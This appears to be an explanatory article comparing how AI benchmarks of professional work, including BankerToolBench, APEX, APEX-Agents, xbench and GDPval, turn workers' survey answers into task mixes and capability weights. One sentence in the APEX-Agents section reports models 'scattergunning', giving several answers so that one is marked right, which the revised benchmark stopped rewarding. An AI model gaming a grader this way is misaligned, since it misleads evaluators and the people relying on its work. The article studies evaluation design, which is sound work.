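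Only 2% of GPT-5.4's outputs passed every criterion that bankers had marked as critical, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that a bank could use 58% of the work. In a separate exercise, bankers gave 172 ratings to outputs from GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and never rated an output as ready to send. They judged that 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate edits and 41% major rework, and that 27% were unusable. Even so, in 69% of cases they would rather have started from the AI's output than from scratch. Twenty-one bankers took part in this review, not the 500 reported in The Decoder's headline.

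Lau and colleagues counted an output as acceptable if it needed at most light edits. They set the passing score at 80 points to best separate acceptable outputs from the others. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks, and it passed 13% of tasks in all three attempts.

An earlier account of the project, *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, reported work with 175 bankers and tests of eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a 33.8% success rate. In the April version, it ranked fifth of nine models, with 52.3 points. The two figures are not comparable because the later version awards partial credit and has tasks of up to 21 hours, compared with up to eight hours in the earlier one.

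Newer models have done better on BankerToolBench and similar tests. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 76.1% in June 2026 for M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The improvement over GPT-5.4 may not all come from the model, because MiniMax ran M3 with different agent software, Claude Code, and used one of its own models as the grader. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), a test of financial modelling in spreadsheets, with 76.67% in October. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* lists a top score of 71.3% on the banking tasks in the APEX-Agents benchmark. Lau and colleagues' revised paper of December 2026 still covers only the original nine models, so April's scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

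### Would a different mix of tasks change the ranking?

Lau and colleagues tested whether changing the points for each criterion would change their ranking of nine models. They tried equal weights, then two other scales, one of which made a critical criterion worth 100 times as much as a trivial one. They also tripled the weight of each of the six types of criterion, such as technical correctness or presentation, one at a time. GPT-5.4 always came first, and at most two neighbouring models swapped places, which gave a rank correlation of 0.944 with the original order. In 500 simulations of mistakes by the AI grader, the top two models never changed.

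BankerToolBench does not test the task mix, the part of the benchmark that the surveys were meant to determine, in the same way, but its scores by category allow a rough version of the test. The table recalculates the overall scores for two other mixes. One uses the respondents' specialisms from the job task analysis, rescaled as above. The other raises client materials from 27% to 50% of the benchmark and shrinks the other categories in proportion.

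| Model | Original mix | Survey specialisms | Half client materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.1 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.6 | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.3 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| GLM 5 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| Grok 4 | 31.4 | 30.4 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4 | 27.9 | 30.8 |

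Reweighting the benchmark's tasks to match the survey's mix of specialisms lowers every model's score by 1.0 to 2.4 points. The models average about 32 points on debt capital markets and 47 on mergers, so a benchmark with few debt tasks makes them look slightly better at banking. The new weights also put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new scores are imprecise because only six tasks carry 16% of the weight.

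The mix matters most for models with uneven strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest of the nine models on client materials, at 60.3, but gets only 49.0 on financial modelling. Its spreadsheets tend to contain typed-in numbers where bankers expect formulas, so the results don't update when someone changes an assumption. In a task on the value of Uber, its workbook had no formulas and put the company's enterprise value at about $175 billion, compared with $85 billion in the marking guide. A benchmark with more slides and fewer spreadsheets would expose this weakness less often.

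Raising client materials from 27% to just over 30% of the benchmark would move Claude Opus 4.6 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their order was already uncertain, because they were nearly tied and each model's score varies by one or two points between runs. If client materials made up 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro would fall to fifth. GPT-5.4's first place is much more secure, because Claude Opus 4.6 would overtake it only if client materials made up about 83% of the benchmark.

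Reweighting can't make up for work that the benchmark barely covers. The two process management tasks are in a category with only three tasks, where the models average 61.2 points, higher than in any other category. If the models did as well on a larger sample of coordination and scheduling work, including more of it would raise their overall scores, but three tasks are too few to tell.

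## How do other AI benchmarks use professionals' accounts of their work?

Lau and colleagues used a formula to turn bankers' ratings into the mix of tasks in BankerToolBench. APEX sets its mix of prompts directly from experts' estimates of how they spend their time. GDPval relies much less on practitioners' answers, using workers' ratings only to help decide which occupations to include.

### APEX: matching prompts to time

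Mercor, a company that pays professionals to create data for AI developers, released the AI Productivity Index (APEX) in October 2025. Version 1 has 200 prompts, split equally among investment banking, management consulting, law and primary care medicine. Each prompt comes with source documents, and the AI has to produce a piece of written work. In a published example, it has to write a legal memo on whether a musician's heir can recover the copyright in her recordings.

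Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) asked the 76 professionals who wrote the prompts for *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* to describe their three to five most common tasks. They used the replies to estimate how people in each job divide their time among six or seven workflows. The table shows the estimates for bankers and the number of prompts each workflow would get if the 50 banking prompts were divided in the same proportions.

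| Workflow | Estimated share of time | Prompts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial modelling and valuation | 30% | 15 |
| Writing pitches to clients | 25% | 12.5 |
| Industry research and due diligence | 20% | 10 |
| Carrying out deals and preparing documents | 15% | 7.5 |
| Internal memos | 5% | 2.5 |
| Client communication and meetings | 5% | 2.5 |

Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025), in *Introducing APEX*, write that the mix of prompts "exactly matches" the experts' estimates. That can't be literally true of four of these six workflows, because an exact match would require a fractional number of prompts. Fennelly and colleagues say only that they used the answers to "steer" the writing of prompts.

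Matching prompts to how professionals spend their time has the same advantages as any weighting by hours, but the time estimates are rough. They come from 18 to 20 people per job, and all are multiples of 5%. Asking only for common tasks also leaves out rare ones, even those where a mistake would do a lot of harm.

A blueprint of this kind controls how many prompts each workflow gets but not what the prompts are about. Corporate lawyers spend 30% of their time drafting and negotiating contracts, yet Fennelly and colleagues list contract redlining (marking up changes to a draft) among the tasks that APEX hardly covers. The medical prompts are supposed to represent primary care, but they lean towards emergency departments, and the designers left outpatient care for later versions. The banking prompts include little on debt capital markets or restructuring, as is also true of BankerToolBench.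 Doctors also spend an estimated 15% of their time on procedures and urgent interventions, but a text-only benchmark can test only how an AI writes about a procedure, not whether it can perform one.

The designers chose the equal split among the four jobs, and it doesn't depend on the time estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first at launch, meeting 64.2% of the marking criteria on average. It also came first in each of the four jobs, so it would have won under any other weighting of them.

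### APEX-Agents: a survey as background for task writers

Mercor followed APEX in January 2026 with APEX-Agents, which tests whether AI agents can complete longer pieces of work using files and office software. Before building it, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (*APEX-Agents*, 2026) surveyed 227 professionals from Mercor's own pool: 58 financial and investment analysts, 77 management consultants and 92 lawyers. The respondents averaged 10.8 years' experience and reported how they divide their working time among six kinds of activity.

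| Activity | Analysts | Consultants | Lawyers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core activities | 47.2% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| Meetings | 14.7% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| Communications | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Administration | 10.4% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Learning | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Non-productive time | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

Respondents spend less than half their time on what they consider the core of their job. Meetings and communications take up 28% of the analysts' time, whereas the bankers behind APEX put only 5% into client communication and meetings. "Financial and investment analysts" is a broader category than bankers from leading firms, and the wording of the question probably matters too. People asked to name their most common tasks may think of models and memos and forget the meetings.

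Respondents also described their core activities in their own words and said what share of their time each one took. Vidgen and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 18 categories. Free-text answers can include work that a designer would have left off a list, but the designer still has to decide how to group the descriptions. Financial modelling took the largest share of analysts' core time, at 23.5%, or about 11% of all their working time. Research took the largest share of core time for lawyers, at 24.9%, and quantitative data analysis for consultants, at 17.8%.

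The task writers saw this analysis, and Vidgen and colleagues say it "informed" their work. This link is much looser than the one in APEX. The 480 tasks are split equally, with 160 for each job, and the kinds of task within a job often look quite different from those in the survey.

- **Analysts:** Research takes 13.6% of core time, but only three of the 160 tasks (2%) are market or sector research. The other 157 all involve some kind of financial model or valuation, whereas financial modelling and quantitative data analysis together make up 36% of core time.
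- **Consultants:** Preparing and giving presentations takes 15.1% of core time, and contact with customers another 10.4%. Only six of the benchmark's 480 tasks, across all three jobs, ask the agent to create or edit a presentation.
- **Lawyers:** The match is closer. Legal research accounts for 29% of the tasks, against 25% of core time, and contract review for 19%, against 15% for contracts and other legal documents.

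These comparisons are approximate because the survey groups work by activity, while the benchmark groups it by the product. A valuation task, for instance, can include some research. Even so, this difference in categories is unlikely to explain the whole gap for analysts.

The way the tasks were made is a likelier explanation. Teams of professionals first spent five to ten days acting out a project, with one of them playing the client. They wrote emails, discussed the work in chat and produced spreadsheets and slides. The 33 resulting "worlds" contain an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote tasks that an agent could complete from those files alone, with criteria that a grader could mark as met or not met. One task is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. This format suits work that ends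 in a number better than work that ends in a presentation. The experts could also test their drafts on leading models and revise them, so how hard a task was for the AI models of 2025 may have influenced whether it was kept.

The benchmark uses meetings and communications as background. An agent can search the project's mail, chat and calendar, but under its instructions it can't ask anyone for help or clarification. In 88% of the tasks, it only has to produce a written reply.

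At launch, Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 23.0%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Their order depends on which jobs are included. If Mercor had left out the lawyers, GPT-5.2 would have led by 25.0% to 23.0%. The survey could not show which jobs to include, because it covered how people divide their time within a job and not how much each job matters.

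### Why the scores of APEX-Agents are hard to compare over time

The launch scores are Pass@1 scores, the percentage of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion in a single attempt. Mercor later made the main measure on its leaderboard the mean score, which gives credit for each criterion met. The mean score is always at least as high as Pass@1. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, has a Pass@1 of 24.0% and a mean score of 39.5%.

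The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about which work AI does badly. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports both measures for xAI's Grok 4.5.

| Job | Pass@1 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| Corporate law | 25.4% | 52.2% |
| Management consulting | 39.9% | 56.2% |

The model does worst in law on Pass@1 but worst in banking on mean score. This is partly because law tasks have between four and five criteria each and banking tasks have about three, so the model has more chances to fail a law task. Which measure better reflects economic value depends on whether almost complete work is useful to the person who asked for it.

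In September 2026, Mercor replaced the benchmark with a revised version, which again uses Pass@1. The new version has 240 tasks, again divided equally among the jobs (Mercor, *APEX-Agents 1.1*). *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 68.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most consistent model, completing 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts.

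The rise from 24.0% to 68.6% reflects changes to the test as well as better models. Bennett and colleagues rewrote tasks that had more than one defensible answer, and they acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores overall. They also stopped rewarding what they call "scattergunning", in which a model gives several answers in case one is right. A banker wouldn't send a client two valuations and leave the client to pick, so this change brings the scoring closer to what makes the work valuable. Progress on the original tasks was already large. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* gives Claude Opus 5 a Pass@1 of 43.5% on the old version. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that the best models' mean scores on that version reached 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking.

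The revision also gave office communications a bigger role. Some details that an agent needs, such as the conventions a firm follows in its analyses, are now in emails and other project files. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. Bennett and colleagues think this lowered their scores. The change tests whether an agent can find what colleagues have already written, but not the rest of the 28% of working time spent on meetings and communications, such as persuading a client or agreeing a plan.

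### xbench: sorting work by whether it can be tested

In *xbench*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a set of benchmarks for AI agents in particular professions. They started with recruitment and marketing because of the size of the markets and because AI was neither very good nor hopeless at the work. They then interviewed people in each field about how they divide their working week among tasks and how important each task is.

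Chen and colleagues then sorted the tasks by whether current AI could do them (feasibility) and whether anyone could score the result (evaluability). The table shows examples from their lists of ten kinds of recruitment work and twelve kinds of influencer marketing, in which companies pay popular social media users to promote products.

| | Evaluable | Not evaluable |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible** | Screening CVs; searching for candidates; finding influencers; reviewing videos | Gathering information through cold calls; career guidance; writing advertisements; producing videos |
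| **Not feasible** | Analysing how a company is organised | Interviewing candidates; negotiating prices with influencers |

Twelve of the 22 kinds of work are both feasible and evaluable, six in each field. The benchmark covers even fewer. Its 50 recruitment tasks consist of working out which companies to recruit from (44%), finding people who fit a description (30%) and filling in a named person's career history (26%). All 50 marketing tasks involve finding influencers for a campaign.

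Sorting the work this way helps readers see what the designers left out and why. Lau and colleagues don't give such reasons for the gaps in BankerToolBench. The main reason xbench leaves out client communication and negotiation is clearly that they are hard to test. Chen and colleagues consider communication a critical skill for senior recruiters but say they lack an automated way to assess it. They estimate that gathering information, which the benchmark covers, takes up more than half of a recruiter's time.

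If designers filter by feasibility, leaving out work that AI can't do, the benchmark won't show when AI becomes able to do it. The feasibility judgements in the table date from 2025, so some may already be wrong. Filtering by evaluability alone would avoid this problem, since a test can include tasks that every current model fails.

Chen and colleagues used the interviews to help decide what to test, but they didn't use the reported hours to set the number of test items. For the items, headhunters supplied cases from their work, and marketing firms supplied past campaigns along with the influencers that clients or experts had finally selected. An agent scores well if it recommends influencers similar to those selected, so the marketing scores depend partly on behavioural data. OpenAI's o3 did best in both fields in May 2025, with 78.5 points out of 100 for recruitment and 50.8 for marketing,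 but those scores are a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

### GDPval: ratings that decide which occupations count

For GDPval, OpenAI started with national accounts and ran no new survey of valuable tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay, roughly the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. The final list has 44 occupations because it includes only four from retail.

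Selecting occupations by total pay favours large ones over highly paid ones. Registered nurses are on the list because together they earn $323 billion a year. Because the selection is made within sectors, the total pay needed to qualify also varies widely. Concierges qualify with only $1.8 billion because they rank fifth in real estate, while an occupation in professional services would have needed more than $108 billion.

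Workers' ratings come in when the designers decide which occupations are mainly digital. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task in O*NET as digital or not. They then gave each task a weight based on O*NET's ratings:

task weight = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3

The divisors are the highest possible values on the three scales. An occupation counts as digital if digital tasks make up at least 60% of its total weight.

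Suppose an occupation has ten tasks. Five are digital, with a frequency of 5 (daily), an importance of 4 and a relevance of 90%. The other five are physical, with a frequency of 2 (more than once a year), an importance of 4.5 and a relevance of 40%. Each digital task gets a weight of 0.80 and each physical task gets 0.53, so the digital tasks make up 60.4% of the total weight and the occupation just qualifies. If every task counted equally, the digital share would be 50% and the occupation would not qualify.

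The formula adds rating points, so daily tasks get only one and a half times the weight of tasks that workers do a few times a year. The ratings therefore matter mainly for occupations near the 60% threshold.

Three of the 44 occupations in the benchmark have no O*NET task ratings from workers: software developers, project management specialists, and financial and investment analysts. For these, Patwardhan and colleagues based the weights on how many times each task appears in O*NET's lists. Workers in these three occupations earn about $388 billion a year, roughly 13% of the total for all 44.

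Once an occupation qualifies, O*NET's ratings have no further role. Every occupation gets 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public set of 220. Allocating the full set in proportion to total pay would instead give general and operations managers about 210 tasks and concierges at most one.

Professionals with at least four years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and matched each one to O*NET's task lists, to encourage broad coverage. Other experts rated how representative each task was of the occupation. The average rating in the full set is 4.43 out of 5, which is good evidence that the individual tasks are realistic. But the experts rated the tasks one at a time, so their ratings aren't evidence that the mix is right. Five discharge plans could each get the top rating and still be a poor sample of a nurse's work. The public set covers 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks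 for these occupations, or 14%.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate each task's dollar value from wages and the experts' own estimates of the hours, which reviewers checked. Values in the public set range from $12.59 to $4,114.20, with a median of $174.81. They don't affect the benchmark's main result, the share of AI deliverables that experts judge to be at least as good as a human's, because every task counts equally. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share, at 47.6%.

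Weighting the tasks by value would probably have lowered the scores. The AI models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. This method assigns longer tasks higher dollar values, so the models were weakest on much of the highest-valued work.

### How the designs compare

Of these four benchmarks, only APEX reports using practitioners' answers to set the number of test items for each kind of work.

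| Benchmark | Who answered | How many | What they reported | How the designers used the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | Bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors who wrote the prompts | 76 | Their three to five most common tasks | To set the mix of prompts within each job |
| APEX-Agents | Analysts, consultants and lawyers | 227 | How they divide their time, with core activities in their own words | As background for the people writing tasks |
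| xbench | Specialists in recruitment and marketing | "Extensive interviews" | Weekly time on each task, and its importance | To map the work before sorting it by feasibility and evaluability |
| GDPval: choosing occupations | Workers and occupation experts in O*NET | At least 45 per occupation where O*NET surveys workplaces | Relevance, frequency and importance of listed tasks | To decide which occupations are mainly digital |
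| GDPval: checking tasks | Professionals whom OpenAI recruited | At least five per occupation | How representative each test item is, and how long it takes | To review the items and estimate their dollar value |

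## How does a list of valuable tasks become a list of capabilities?

A benchmark built task by task can cover only a small part of the work people do. GDPval's public set, for example, leaves out most of the O*NET tasks for its occupations. If dozens of tasks depend on a capability such as planning, a designer can measure that capability once and use the result to predict how an AI model will do on all of them, including those nobody has turned into a test.

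Some evidence suggests that such predictions work. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for scoring the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. From these ratings and the past answers of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues could predict whether a model would get a particular question right. On new benchmarks, their predictions were better than those of methods that learn from the wording of the questions.

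Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task needs levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. To make this kind of prediction about a task at work, someone has to judge which abilities the task needs and how much of each.

### Equipping a robot helper

Prunty and colleagues asked workers to make part of this judgement. They recruited 125 people through companies and 414 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. After they removed people who didn't finish, rushed or failed a quiz, 410 remained, in six job domains that ranged from warehouse work to programming. The survey took about half an hour and had four steps:

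1. Respondents chose the five activities most important to their role from a list of 18, which included checking, problem solving and building rapport.
2. They ranked the five and reported how many hours a week they spent on each.
3. They read definitions and examples of 18 capabilities and took a quiz on them.
4. For each of their five activities, they imagined equipping a robot helper. They picked the five capabilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them.

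An activity gets five points from each respondent who ranks it first, four from each who ranks it second, and so on down to one. It gets zero from anyone who leaves it out. Its importance is the average of these points. If one worker ranks checking first, another ranks it fourth and a third doesn't choose it, its importance is (5 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 2.3. Prunty and colleagues average the capability points in a similar way, but only over the respondents who chose the activity. A capability that one of them leaves out counts as zero.

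Dividing each capability's average by the activity's total gives weights that add up to 1. A model's suitability for the activity is then a weighted mean of its capability levels:

suitability = (*w*₁ × *a*₁^*p* + *w*₂ × *a*₂^*p* + …)^(1/*p*)

*w* is a capability's weight, *a* is the model's level on it, and *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of *p* penalise weaknesses more. Prunty and colleagues set *p* to 0, which gives the weighted geometric mean, *a*₁^*w*₁ × *a*₂^*w*₂ × ….

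For example, the weights for building rapport might be 50% for language, 30% for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people want and believe) and 20% for planning.

| Model | Language | Theory of mind | Planning | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 100 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model X wins on the ordinary average but loses on the geometric mean, because it can hardly plan at all. Choosing between the two averages requires a judgement about the work, namely whether someone who talks well but can't plan is good at building rapport, and the survey didn't ask respondents to make it. In this study, the choice had little effect on which model came first. Prunty and colleagues tried seven values of *p* from −2 to 2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models they profiled, came first at every value for 17 of the 18 activities.

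### What workers put first

Respondents gave the most weight to problem solving (an average of 2.04 out of 5), followed by decision making (1.78), checking (1.44) and researching (1.35). Each person had 15 points to spread over 18 activities, so the average activity got 0.83. Coding got only 0.38, although it is among the activities AI developers test most. The averages give all six domains equal weight, and few warehouse or hotel workers write code, but coding got only 0.68 even in the domain that includes programmers, where using a computer and analysing data each got 1.89.

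The activities that workers consider most important are often not the ones that take most of their time. Computer use takes 15.7 hours a week but scores only 0.96 for importance, while checking takes 10.2 hours and scores higher. Tool use takes 14.7 hours and scores 0.67. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the hours are averages among people who chose the activity, while the importance scores count everyone else as zero. If a tenth of respondents chose tool use, it would average about 1.5 hours across all respondents. The survey also covered hours only for each person's top five activities, so it can't show how much time people spend on work they consider unimportant.

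Five capabilities got the most points for nearly every activity: planning, language, semantic memory (remembering facts), procedural memory (remembering how to do things) and working memory (holding several pieces of information in mind). Prunty and colleagues call these a "shared cognitive core". Activities differ mainly in which other capabilities they need. For example, work with people draws more on social abilities, and analysis more on recognising patterns. Out of 100 points, hospitality and sales workers gave theory of mind 1.7 more than the average, and warehouse workers gave spatial reasoning 2.1 more.

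With a common core of capabilities, benchmark designers could use one good set of planning tests to learn about many jobs. But some of the similarity between domains may come from the survey's broad categories. A mechanic and an accountant can both choose "problem solving" and mean quite different work. Even with such broad categories, the average correlation between two domains' capability scores is only 0.63. Some of the remaining differences are probably noise, because two of the domains have fewer than 40 respondents.

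The core also limits what the survey can add to a comparison of models. Because the weights are similar across all 18 activities, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first and Gemini 3 Flash second for every one at the standard settings. Someone choosing between those two would make the same choice without the survey. The weights are more useful for deciding what to test.

### From workers' weights to measurement priorities

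Prunty and colleagues mainly use their survey results to find work that AI could take over, so they look for activities that are important and suit current models. A benchmark designer could use the same survey to find capabilities that workers consider important but existing tests cover badly.

The study contains most of what this comparison needs. To profile the six models, Prunty and colleagues assembled 19,535 questions from 22 existing datasets. Two AI models rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability it demands. Level 1 is meant to be a demand most adults could meet, and level 5 one that only a small minority could. Questions that needed one capability often needed certain others too, so Prunty and colleagues merged the capabilities into eight dimensions. The table shows the four dimensions that contain the shared core, with object permanence (knowing that things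 still exist when out of sight) for comparison.

| Dimension in the test battery | Core capabilities it includes | Questions that need it | Of these, level 3 | Of these, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, procedural memory | 94% | 11% | 0% |
| Language | Language | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Information integration and control | Working memory | 100% | 15% | 1% |
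| Semantic memory | Semantic memory | 99% | 9% | 7% |
| Object permanence | None | 36% | 6% | 7% |

Nearly every question in existing tests draws on all the core capabilities, but hardly any of the questions are difficult. No question reaches level 5 on any dimension, and 97% need language only at level 1 or 2. A designer who only counted questions could therefore overestimate how well the tests cover these capabilities. The tests may show that a model can follow ordinary prose, but they are a poor measure of whether it can draft a contract that two hostile parties will accept.

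The figures for planning look worse than they should because planning is merged with other capabilities into one dimension, and a question's score on that dimension is the average of its scores on the separate capabilities. A question that needs planning at level 5, mental simulation at 4, procedural memory at 3 and no spatial reasoning gets an average of 3. This averaging can't explain the lack of hard language questions, because language is a dimension of its own.

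Planning still looks like the best candidate for new tests. Workers consider it important, hard questions are scarce, and the models are weak at it. Prunty and colleagues also acknowledge that their mostly text-based battery contains little long-term planning or interactive tool use. On the study's logarithmic scale, the six models average 1.99 for action planning and simulation, compared with 5.59 for semantic memory, the ability to remember facts. Workers consider semantic memory important too, but more of the existing questions on it are hard and the models already do well. The models include small and older ones such as GPT-4o mini, so a designer would want to repeat the comparison with current systems before commissioning any questions.

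### When researchers judge the abilities

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier attempt to compare what work needs with what AI benchmarks test. It uses 59 tasks from O*NET and two large surveys of workers, the European Working Conditions Survey and the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. The surveys show how often people in an occupation do things like reading bills or lifting heavy loads. Six researchers, rather than workers, judged which of 14 abilities each task requires, marking an ability only if every instance of the task needs it. After they discussed the results and repeated the exercise, their average agreement rose from 81% to 88%.

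Tolan and colleagues also linked the 14 abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. They measured research activity by how often each benchmark appeared in an archive of AI news and papers from 2008 to 2018. Most occupations needed abilities for dealing with people, but they found almost no research activity on understanding other minds or on metacognition (judging one's own abilities and limits). Visual processing had a lot of research activity, although few occupations relied on it heavily.

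That gap has since narrowed in the number of tests, but hard tests still seem to be in short supply. Four datasets on emotions and theory of mind supply about 31% of the questions in Prunty and colleagues' battery. However, only 8% of the battery's questions that need social cognition need it at level 3 or above.

The annotators' judgements had a large effect on some results. Tolan and colleagues counted an ability as required if at least two of the six annotators marked it. For resolving conflicts and negotiating, all six marked communication and only two marked quantitative and logical reasoning, yet both count as equally necessary in the final mapping. To test the effect of such choices, Tolan and colleagues raised and lowered the annotations by one standard deviation and re-ranked 119 occupations by their exposure to AI research. Electrotechnology engineers stayed near the top. Hotel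 and restaurant managers moved from the 12th percentile to the 62nd with the higher annotations, and assemblers fell from the 27th to the 4th.

Zhou and colleagues later built on this work by replacing yes-or-no answers with levels of demand, and Prunty and colleagues used the same approach for their test battery.

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) started from tasks in a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers. The Danish researchers had picked these tasks because ChatGPT seemed likely to halve the time they take, so the list reflects what AI was already good for rather than what workers found valuable. Miller and Tang sorted the tasks into six capabilities by discussing them with each other. They then applied these capabilities to the 100 tasks for which people most often used Anthropic's Claude, and looked for benchmarks that test each capability.

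| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Suitable benchmark found? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | No |
| Generation | 25.5% | Yes |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | Yes |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can need several capabilities. The most useful result is that reviewing work accounted for so much use but had no widely adopted benchmark. But Miller and Tang started from tasks that suited ChatGPT, so their method would tend to miss any capability that AI lacked at the time.

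Miller and Tang's six capabilities are also closer to kinds of task than to underlying abilities. Reviewing a contract and reviewing computer code both count as "reviewing work", but a model could be good at one and bad at the other. They linked all of the top 100 tasks to at least one of the six, but this is weak support for the scheme because categories this broad would fit almost any office task.

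### Can workers see which abilities they use?

Asking workers avoids relying on a handful of researchers, but it assumes that workers know how they think when they do their jobs. Prunty and colleagues' results are at least fairly consistent between respondents from companies and respondents from Prolific. The two groups' capability points for an activity had an average correlation of 0.80. The groups also agreed closely about where language and empathy matter, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96. The correlation was zero for spatial reasoning and slightly negative for causal reasoning. Prunty and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to the small number of respondents who chose these capabilities.

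Both groups could overlook the same things, so their agreement doesn't show that the answers are right. Tolan and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we "know more than we can tell". A warehouse worker who leaves a pallet behind a shelf and comes back for it relies on object permanence, but is unlikely to think of it as one of the five main abilities the job requires. Respondents rarely chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition. Prunty and colleagues suspect this is because people don't notice themselves using these abilities, not because the work doesn't require them.

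People take object permanence for granted in a colleague, but the six models' average score on it was 0.29, the lowest of the eight dimensions. If nobody chooses a capability for an activity, its weight is zero, and a model's failure at it has no effect on the suitability score. If nobody chose object permanence, a designer who followed the survey would have no reason to test it.

The limit of five capabilities makes this worse, since even a respondent who recognises a sixth cannot report it. The problem may also affect the choice of activities. Listening, which the survey defines to include taking instructions and reading documents, came last of the 18, although it is hard to think of a job without it.

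Leaving the judgement to researchers doesn't fully solve the problem. Tolan and colleagues suspect that their task data omits basic abilities, such as moving around or understanding that other people have goals, because everyone assumes that a human worker has them. It would be safer to test such abilities whatever the survey finds, and use workers' answers to decide how to divide the rest of the benchmark.

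Some of what workers do report gets lost later. Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities because the two AI raters couldn't agree on how much the test questions demand them. One was attention and self-control, and the other was remembering to carry out a plan. Workers had given them about 7 of every 100 points. Merging the remaining capabilities into dimensions loses more detail. For example, planning and spatial reasoning end up in the same dimension, so moving points from one to the other doesn't change a model's suitability score.

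### Importance and difficulty

Even if workers could see every ability they use, dividing 100 points among the abilities would show only their relative importance, not the level a task needs. Scheduling a team meeting and planning a hospital evacuation might both get 40 points for planning. The model from the start of this section has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2. If one task needs levels of 0, 2, 1 and 0 and another needs 0, 4, 2 and 0, the proportions are the same, so both tasks could get identical weights and the model would get the same suitability score for each. The model has enough of every ability for the first task, but its level of 2 in the second ability is below the 4 that the other task needs.

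O*NET rates how important a skill is to an occupation separately from the level of skill the occupation needs. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* gives the example of speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals, although lawyers need a higher level of it to argue in front of judges and juries. Eight O*NET analysts gave active listening an average of 4.00 for importance and 4.75 for level for chief executives. For facilities managers, O*NET reports 3.75 on both scales. The difference in importance is small enough to be chance, but the difference in level is a full point. A designer who looked only at importance would give both occupations much the same listening test.

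Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they measured importance, not demand. Their scores can therefore suggest which model fits an activity better, but can't give the probability that the model will succeed. Rating the demands of real tasks with rubrics would fix this, though they consider it impractical for workers to do across a whole organisation. It should be easier for a benchmark designer, who need only rate the tasks in the blueprint. The designer would then take each task's weight from the survey and the level of each capability it requires from the rubrics.

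For instance, tasks A, B and C in the earlier example took up 26%, 49% and 25% of working hours. If they need planning at levels 1, 4 and 3 respectively, about half of a planning test should be at level 4. We could not have calculated that share from workers' 100 points.

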